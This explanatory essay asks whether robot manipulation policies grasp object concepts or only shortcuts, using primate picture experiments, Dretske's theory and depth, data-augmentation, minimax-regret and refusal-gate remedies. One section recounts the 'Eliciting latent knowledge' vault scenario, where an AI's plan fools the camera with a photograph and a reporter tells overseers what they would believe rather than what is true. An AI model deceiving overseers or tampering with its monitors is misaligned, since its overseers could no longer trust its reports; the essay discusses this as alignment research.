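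Later research suggests that true grasping is less common than this might imply. *To Grasp or Not to Grasp* (2012) compared how nine-month-olds responded to realistic photographs, coloured outlines, abstract blobs and blank pages. The infants mostly rubbed or patted all four. They grasped at the photographs more than at the rest, but only 24% of them grasped exclusively at photographs. Some of the infants who grasped at pictures in earlier studies may therefore have been exploring an interesting page rather than trying to pick up the pictured object.

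In *Behavioural responses to photographs by pictorially naive baboons*, Parron, Call and Fagot (2008) studied 55 baboons, four gorillas and seven chimpanzees, none with any known experience of pictures. They first trained each animal to choose a slice of banana over a pebble, then offered it other pairs. Parron gives the detailed results in a later review, *Pictorial Competence in Primates* (2018).

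| Choice | Baboons | Gorillas | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real banana or picture of banana | Real banana | Real banana | Real banana |
| Picture of banana or real pebble | Picture of banana | Picture of banana | No clear preference |
| Picture of banana or picture of pebble | Picture of banana (43 of 46); 17 ate it | Picture of banana; all 4 ate it | No clear preference; none ate it |

The last of these tests was the only one in which the animals could handle what they had chosen. Of the 43 baboons that took the picture of the banana, 16 only grasped it, five smelled it, five brought it to their mouths and 17 ate some or all of it.

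The difference between chimpanzees and the other species may not be real. There were only seven chimpanzees, and Parron describes a later experiment in which researchers recorded four cases of eating the picture among 32 chimpanzees that had probably seen pictures before.

The training may have encouraged some of the choices, because it rewarded the animals for taking whatever looked more like a banana, but it doesn't explain why they ate paper. An inability to see the difference doesn't explain it either, since the same species reliably preferred the real slice when both were available. Parron and colleagues conclude that the baboons confused the picture with the object but treated it as a poor example of a banana.

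Reaching for a picture of a banana doesn't by itself show that a baboon lacks a concept of a banana. The baboon can find bananas, choose them over other things and eat them, but it had no experience of pictures, or of anything that looked like food and turned out to be paper. Similarly, DexVLA's attempts to grasp the photograph are compatible with its having a concept of a bottle that was never tested against pictures.

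This isn't evidence that DexVLA has the concept either. We credit the baboon with a concept of bananas because of everything else it does with them, and the other evidence about robot policies is much weaker. Several robot policies have also reached for the place where an object used to be merely because the surroundings were familiar, whereas nothing in these experiments suggests that baboons do this with bananas.

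### The diamond in the vault

A thought experiment from AI safety research raises the same problem for a far more capable system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that operates a vault with a diamond inside. The AI considers many plans and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each. It then carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people.

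Some of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one has gone. A crude way to tamper with the camera would be to hold a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. In all these cases, the diamond would look safe in the footage. In a follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the task as distinguishing predictions that the diamond will actually remain from predictions that it will only appear to.

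Christiano and colleagues assume the AI has the relevant information, because it could hardly predict the footage from a tampered camera without representing the tampering in some way. They therefore propose training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter has access to the AI's internal computations, and people train it on simple cases where they know the right answer.

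At least two reporters would pass this training perfectly. The direct translator converts what the AI has worked out about the vault into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. As long as people judge every training case correctly, the two give identical answers, so training doesn't favor either. If people make mistakes, the simulator does better because it reproduces them. The two give different answers only when a plan fools people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

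This is the disjunction problem again, with "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" as the two candidates. The problem can persist even when a system has plenty of information. DexVLA may have treated the photograph as a bottle because it never represented the difference between the two, but the vault's AI can represent whether the diamond is really there and its reporter can still give the wrong answer.

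World-action models are more like the vault's AI than DexVLA is. To predict what a wrist camera will show as the hand approaches a photograph, such a model would have to represent in some form that the pictured bottle is flat. But training would encourage this only if the videos included such scenes.

### Correct choices in tests that separate the candidates

The most direct evidence is how the policy behaves in tests like those in the apple example, where the intended concept and the alternatives would lead to different actions. These tests can be run without examining the network's internals, and they measure what users care about.

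The baboons appeared to understand the difference between a real banana and a picture of one when they were offered both together, but not when they were offered only pictures. So a robot should be tested with the photograph both alone and beside the real object.

Researchers also need a fair number of trials. A policy that reaches for photographs 5% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 59 trials in a row, so a perfect score in 59 trials only makes it likely that the true error rate is below 5%.

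Trials can eliminate only the rules that someone thought to test, no matter how many trials there are. If every photograph in the test appeared on a screen, a policy that had learned "reach for bottles, except on screens" would score perfectly, but it might still reach for a bottle on a printed poster. Each new contrast eliminates some of the remaining rules but leaves others.

### An internal state that causes the choice

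A policy can also make the correct choice for the wrong reason, for example if an unfamiliar input merely disrupts it. Probes and activation patching could help rule this out, much as the masking experiments on π0.5 showed that it was using an object's position.

Suppose researchers find a number inside the network that is high for real bottles and low for photographs of them, and raising it makes the arm reach for a photograph. Unlike the arm's choices alone, this result would show that the policy has information that separates the two and uses it to decide whether to reach.

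It still wouldn't show that the number is about bottles, because the number might measure depth or the absence of glare from a screen. The researchers would call it "real bottle" because that is how they sorted their examples, so their intentions would supply the content, as the teacher's did in Dretske's theory. To separate these possibilities, they would have to check how the number, rather than the arm, responds to a matt print, a cardboard relief with a bottle printed on it, and a real bottle behind glass.

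### Correction after touch contradicts sight

Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat is down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to the surface, where they die. It is unclear whether the magnets then wrongly indicate where there is little oxygen or correctly indicate the direction of the magnetic field. The bacteria have only one way of detecting the sediment, so there is no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

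The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that giving them another sense would not be enough, because their state could then be about "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore suggested in 1986 that a creature can represent the distant thing itself only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. No fixed list of signals would then cover everything the state responds to.

Touch gives a robot another way to detect a bottle. When its gripper closes on a photograph of one, it meets a flat surface instead of a round one. If the policy then stops treating the picture as a bottle, even though the image hasn't changed, that is good evidence that its goal isn't defined purely by appearance. Unlike the other two kinds of evidence, this one also tests whether the policy can correct its own mistakes.

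Failing this test is no evidence that a policy lacks the concept if the policy can't sense or remember the failed grasp.

A policy may also stop reaching for pictures without having the intended concept. All the baboons responded in the first test trial, but only half still did three trials later. Parron describes two ways experience can change how an animal treats a picture. The animal may come to see it as a picture of something, or it may lose interest and treat it as a meaningless pattern. Either change would stop it from reaching. A robot might similarly learn to avoid that screen, or to try somewhere else after any failed grasp.

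Researchers could separate these possibilities with a few more trials. A robot that has learned something about pictures should give up sooner on a new photograph of a different object. It should still pick up a real bottle in front of the same screen. If it also recognises what the picture shows, it should be able to put a can next to "the photograph of the bottle" when asked.

Even then, the policy's state might be about things that look and feel like bottles. Barry Loewer raised a version of this objection to Dretske, arguing that a creature learns only a limited number of ways to detect anything before it dies, so a complete list of signals exists after all. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues don't rely on extra sensors to protect the diamond because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them. A robot arm that packs detergent doesn't search for ways to fool its own sensors,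 so touch is a much safer check in its case. Touch would distinguish a bottle from a photograph, but not from a plastic dummy of the same shape and weight.

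## Which changes to sensing and training make these failures rarer?

A remedy that stops a robot from reaching for photographs has to give the policy information that distinguishes a picture from the real object, and train the policy to use it. Researchers have tested most remedies on moved, missing or similar objects, so good results may not extend to pictures and reflections.

### Adding depth to a trained policy

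PointVLA, the only policy that did not try to pick up the photograph on the conveyor belt, is DexVLA with a depth camera. In DexVLA, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters processes the camera images and the instruction, and an "action expert" with 1 billion parameters turns the result into movements. The action expert is a stack of 32 blocks, each of which updates a list of numbers and passes it to the next.

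Li and colleagues expected to have far less data with depth than without it, so they wanted to keep what DexVLA had learned from ordinary images. They froze the action expert except for its final layers, which means that further training could not change the rest. The depth camera produces a point cloud, a set of points in 3D space that lie on visible surfaces. A small network summarises the cloud as a list of numbers, and an adapter converts this list to the size that a block uses. The block's output then becomes:

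new output = old output + adapter(point cloud)

To choose which blocks should receive depth information, the researchers removed blocks from a version of DexVLA trained to fold shirts. Removing any of the first 11 greatly reduced performance because the gripper no longer closed tightly. Among the later blocks, they could remove up to five in a row before the robot failed. They added depth information to five of these later blocks, where it was least likely to disrupt existing skills. Using only five also saved computing time.

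The depth camera adds a cue that differs when the bottle is a photograph, but every bottle in the training data was still real, so the correlation remains there. PointVLA apparently learned to use this cue, perhaps because depth also makes real grasps more precise, though the evidence is only three trials with a photograph.

### When depth helps and when policies ignore it

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, tested RAX with and without depth. RAX is a system in which a language model writes control programs for a robot, tries them out and revises them. On three simulated tasks, the programs averaged 31.1 out of 100 with depth and 13.8 without it.

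In a toast-making task, the program without depth pressed the toaster's lever to a fixed height, and 36 of its 45 test runs failed at that step. The program with depth measured how far the lever had moved and rejected implausible measurements, such as a slot that was not level with the top of the toaster. A check like this would probably reject a toaster photograph lying flat on the table.

RAX uses depth because its programs explicitly calculate with it, but a learned policy can receive the same measurements and ignore them. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, investigated when this happens. They trained the policy ACT to pick up and stack cubes in simulation, and gave its depth images the flaws of a real wrist camera. The real camera's distance measurements had small errors (noise) and were missing for some pixels (holes). At the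 robot's typical working distance, holes covered about a sixth of the wrist image.

The table shows how much depth changed the success rate compared with colour images alone. The ranges cover three different image-processing networks.

| Depth images | Picking up a cube | Stacking cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, no holes | +9.9 to +10.0 points | +19.3 points |
| 20 times the noise, no holes | +5.6 to +11.0 | |
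| Normal noise and holes | −1.3 to +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Holes filled in and marked as valid | +7.1 to +10.6 | |

The gains with holes were small enough that they could be due to chance. To check whether the policies used depth at all, the researchers swapped in depth images from a different scene. This lowered success by 8 to 33 points in policies trained without holes, but by no more than 2.4 points in policies trained with them. The second group had learned to rely on colour, so a depth camera would probably not stop them from reaching for a photograph.

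Each policy also received a mask that marked the missing pixels. Filling in those pixels with nearby values didn't help if the mask still marked them as missing. Apparently, the policies ignored the whole depth image because the mask regularly marked parts of it as missing.

A policy trained on complete depth images can do worse with a real sensor, whose depth images have holes, than a policy that uses only colour. When holes appeared only after training, success was 14 points below the colour-only policy for one network and 27 points below it for another.

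These experiments included no VLAs, but they suggest one reason PointVLA benefited from depth. Its depth camera was above the belt, and Rasool and colleagues measured holes in only about 2% of the image from a camera further from the scene.

Two ordinary cameras side by side can provide depth cues without the gaps that depth sensors can leave. In *StereoPolicy*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a policy that compares the left and right images directly and learns from demonstrations which differences matter. On five real tabletop tasks with 20 trials each, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 43% for ordinary colour images, 41% to 45% for colour with sensor depth, and 14% to 27% for point clouds.

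A policy that received both images but had no component for comparing them succeeded in only 45% of trials. This supports the earlier point that a second viewpoint helps only if the policy compares the two views. In simulation, StereoPolicy worked best when the distance between the cameras was about a tenth of the distance to the object. With a focal length of 600 pixels, this spacing produces a disparity of about 60 pixels.

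In one real-world task, the robot had to hang up a glass cup that was missing from the depth camera's image. All the policies that used sensor depth or point clouds failed every trial. StereoPolicy, which compares two images, succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, so this approach only partly solves the problem of transparent objects.

A policy can also use 3D shape that another network infers from ordinary images. In *GeoAlign*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate a large model that estimates 3D shape from several views. Adding this network to an existing policy raised average success on four simulated tasks from 14.5% to 24.8%. The method avoids the cost of a depth sensor, but the network could wrongly infer a solid bottle from a photograph of one, because things that look like bottles are usually solid.

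### Why a mirror can mislead a depth sensor

Depth sensors calculate distance as if light had travelled in a straight line from the surface they measure. Suppose a bottle stands 20 cm in front of a mirror and the sensor is 60 cm from the glass. Light from the bottle travels 20 cm to the mirror and about 60 cm more to the sensor, so the sensor can show a solid bottle about 80 cm away, which is 20 cm behind the glass.

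A depth sensor that emits its own light may receive nothing back from a mirror, because the mirror reflects the light elsewhere. This leaves a hole in the depth image, and filling it with values from nearby pixels could add a surface that isn't there.

Liu and colleagues mention Mirror3D, a method that estimates the mirror's position and uses it to correct the depth image. The reflected bottle would then become part of a flat surface. But the method first has to recognise that there is a mirror.

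Training with mirrors might also help. UMI, a hand-held device for recording demonstrations, has side mirrors that give its camera extra viewpoints, and its developers found that correcting the mirrored views could improve results. The policies in the mirror benchmark had no extra training with mirrors, so we don't know how much such training would reduce their failures.

### Demonstrations that separate the features

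Adding demonstrations helps only if some of them contradict the shortcut. We can measure this with conditional mutual information, I(d; e | s), which is how much the evidence e reduces our uncertainty about the correct movement d if we already know the shortcut feature s. When the apple is always in the same place, its appearance adds zero bits, because the place already determines the movement.

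If the apple is equally often on the left and on the right, the policy can no longer find it by going to its usual place. Colour is enough to identify the correct side, so shape still adds no information. If the other side holds a red block, colour no longer distinguishes the two objects, and the policy has to use shape. A photograph of the apple matches it in both colour and outline, so the policy then needs another cue, such as depth.

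Instructions need the same treatment. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy trained on images alone that succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also received instructions. The instructions added little because the scenes were so closely tied to the tasks.

Policies use instructions more when several tasks share a scene. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of GR00T N1.7 on the ten LIBERO "goal" tasks, all set in one kitchen. When the instruction named a different task, the two versions completed it in 92% and 96% of trials.

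The policy can still learn the instruction shortcut that Zhang and colleagues found, in which the arm goes to where the named object was during training. The training data therefore have to vary both which object the instruction names and where that object is.

### PerturBot

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, tested several such changes on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on pick-and-place demonstrations that they had altered in three ways:

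- They edited images of other objects into the wrist camera's view, away from the gripper's path, and kept the recorded movement.
- They added detailed descriptions of each step, such as which hand grasps which object and where.
- They cut recordings of random movements and failed attempts into segments, and labelled each segment with what the robot actually did.

Each policy attempted the same 50 tasks. In separate tests, the researchers placed a distracting object near the wrist camera or made the gripper close on nothing.

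| Training data | Completed task | Went for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many ordinary demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| With inserted objects | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| With detailed descriptions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| With relabelled segments | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| With all three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |

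Doubling the ordinary data barely changed either failure. Inserting objects mainly reduced the first, and relabelling segments mainly reduced the second. This is good evidence that the content of the new data mattered more than the amount. The inserted objects also had to be placed where the recorded movement would still be correct. When the researchers placed them anywhere, including in the gripper's path, the success rate was 40%, slightly lower than with the original data.

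A policy can avoid distractors simply by ignoring its camera. Without the wrist camera, π0.5 went for the distractor only 12% of the time, but it completed just 26% of the tasks. The researchers therefore created GroundFscore, which compares a policy's responses to pairs of inputs:

GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) ÷ (S + 1 − R)

R measures how much the movement changes when it should stay the same. When the movement should change, S is the fraction of the required change that occurs. A policy with R = 0.2 and S = 0.6 scores 0.69. A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 and S = 0, and scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for task success.

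The objects PerturBot inserted were only pictures, so the policy practised ignoring things that weren't there. But they were distractors rather than copies of the requested object, so this training doesn't teach the policy to tell a bottle from a photograph of one. Researchers could extend the method by inserting a photograph of the bottle beside the real one and keeping the recorded movement unchanged.

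### Training against the worst case

All these changes to the data require someone to decide how often each contrast should appear. Minimax regret training leaves that choice to an algorithm. A policy's regret in an environment is the highest reward any policy could get there minus the reward this policy gets. Training is meant to minimize the policy's largest regret across all environments.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. In environment A, which makes up 99% of training, the cheese is in the corner. In environment B, the other 1%, it is somewhere else.

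| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average reward in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Finds the cheese, but slowly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Finds the cheese quickly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it ranks the policy that goes to the corner above the one that finds the cheese slowly. The best policy beats the corner policy by only 0.01, and training may stop before finding the best policy. Under minimax regret, the corner policy is the worst of the three, because an adversary can keep choosing environment B.

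*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a guarantee for this objective. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value, its average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the environments available to the adversary. With ε = 0.05, this rules out the corner policy but still allows a policy that pursues a proxy if doing so lowers its reward by 0.05 or less.

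The guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose environments that separate the goals, the reward is correct in those environments, and training gets close to the lowest possible regret.

The main theorem also assumes that the policy's inputs identify its environment, which may not hold for photographs. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for grasping a real bottle and 1 for leaving a photograph alone, but the images are identical in both cases. If it reaches with probability p, its regret is 1 − p for the bottle and p for the photograph. No training method can reduce the larger of these below 0.5 without a sensor that distinguishes the bottle from the photograph. For such cases, the paper gives a weaker guarantee that allows for the regret no policy could avoid.

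The researchers tested the idea in three grid-world games, using algorithms that estimate regret and train more often on mazes where it is high. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained the ordinary way learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes had it elsewhere. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when that share was 1%, and with some methods it could be even lower.

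The main difficulty is estimating regret, because the highest possible reward is usually unknown. With exact values from a maze solver, the strongest method learned the right goal in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Without the solver, it estimated the highest possible reward in each maze as the highest it had obtained there so far. It then did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. High rewards were hard to reach by chance when there were few chests, so the method probably underestimated its regret.

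The methods also can't train on a contrast they never encounter. When no maze separated the two goals, the methods failed unless they could create one by editing existing mazes. Likewise, a simulator for the bottle-packing robot would have to be able to include photographs of bottles in its scenes.

### Looking again, touching and giving up

A robot can also collect evidence before it acts. In one simulated task, a program written by RAX moved the wrist camera to 7 cm above a can, measured the lid again, and rejected anything whose top wasn't shaped like a can. A picture lying flat on the table might well fail this check.

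Because RAX's programs locate each object anew, they also cope better with changed positions. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with objects in new places, they succeeded in 76.0% of trials without practice on the new layouts, compared with 42.3% for VPP2 and 20.8% for π0.5. Pathway-Separated Guidance also helps π0.5 find moved objects, but only by strengthening a signal that the policy already has.

RAX needs practice and computing time to do this. It used up to 20 practice episodes for each LIBERO task. When it learned to put a banana in a real air fryer, its first success took 72 minutes of computation, although the finished program needed only 18 seconds.

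Touch can correct poor camera measurements. In a test with a transparent board, RAX lowered its closed gripper in steps of 1.5 mm until the force changed, and estimated the board's height as 24.7 mm, close to the true height of 25 mm. A robot could use the same method to discover that a pictured bottle is a flat screen.

Designers could also program a robot to stop after three failed grasps. It would still reach for a photograph, but no more than three times. The robot would also give up on some real objects, depending on how reliably it grasps them. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and failures are independent, it would give up on fewer than 1% of real bottles. At a success rate of 40%, it would give up on about 22%.

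PerturBot shows that training can make a policy respond to an empty gripper. After the training, π0.5 lifted much less often when a grasp had failed. But relabelling recordings can't teach the robot to reopen its gripper and try again if no recording contains that movement.

### Declining a request

Jang and colleagues tested six policies with an empty instruction, running 200 trials on each. All six moved in every trial, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of trials. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, a version of GR00T N1.7 always moved and completed some other task in 63.5% of trials.

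The researchers tried three ways to stop this. The first, adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, stopped none of the policies.

They also tried a gate that compares the policy's first planned movements under the given instruction with those under an empty one. If the two are almost the same, the robot stays still. For five of the policies, the gate stopped at least 96% of trials with an empty, vague or meaningless instruction, and wrongly stopped 0% to 5% of trials with a valid one. For π0.5, it stopped 22% of trials with a valid instruction, and the success rate fell from 96% to 73.5%.

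False refusals can outnumber the mistakes that the gate prevents. If one input in 100 contains no task, a gate that wrongly refuses 5% of valid requests would block about 50 of them in every 1,000 inputs, while catching at most ten inputs without a task.

The third method was to fine-tune GR00T N1.7 to stay still when the instruction contained no task. The fine-tuned versions completed no tasks after empty, vague or meaningless instructions, and their success on valid ones hardly changed. But they always moved when the instruction named a missing object, and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials. In training, every instruction that looked like a task had named an object that was present, so the models learned a new shortcut of moving based on the instruction alone, without checking the scene.

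Other systems check the image for the named object. *RationalVLA* (2025) uses a vision-language model that can output a rejection signal instead of starting a movement. In one example, RationalVLA rejected an instruction that named a missing orange block, while an ordinary VLA put a red block in the cabinet. The object finder that Vo and colleagues added to π0 also greatly reduced grasps of wrong objects.

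These checks may not work for photographs. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists six kinds of request that a robot should decline, including those that are contradictory, physically impossible or for missing objects. If only a photograph of an apple is present, a request to pick up the apple is a request for a missing object. But a system that searches the camera image for an apple could find the one in the photograph and let the robot proceed.

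### Comparing the remedies

Of the remedies in the table, only a depth camera has results with a photograph, and none has results with reflections.

| Remedy | Correlation it addresses | Evidence | Cost | Tested on pictures or reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Appearance and solidity, by adding a cue rather than changing the data | About 10 to 19 points in simulation with complete depth, little or no clear gain with holes | Extra sensor and data; unreliable on glass and mirrors | Photograph only, 3 trials |
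| Comparing two camera images | Appearance and solidity, again by adding a cue | 59% success, against 43% with ordinary images | Paired cameras with suitable spacing | No |
| Several tasks in one scene | Scene and task | GR00T N1.7 followed 92% to 96% of changed instructions | More varied demonstrations | No |
| PerturBot | Prominent object and target; closing the gripper and lifting | Success rose from 42% to 84% | Image editing, labelling and recordings of failures | No |
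| Minimax regret | Any proxy that the available environments can expose | Worked with 1% separating mazes where ordinary training needed 10% | Simulator, correct reward and good regret estimates | No |
| Looking again and touching | Object and usual place | RAX reached 76% with moved objects, against 42.3% for VPP2 | Practice episodes and computing time | No |
| Gate for missing instructions | Receiving an input and starting to move | Worked for five of six policies | Blocked 0% to 5% of valid requests, and 22% for π0.5 | No |
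| Checking for the named object | Request and presence of the object | Versions of π0 and π0-FAST left wrong objects alone in about 95% of trials | Extra model | No |
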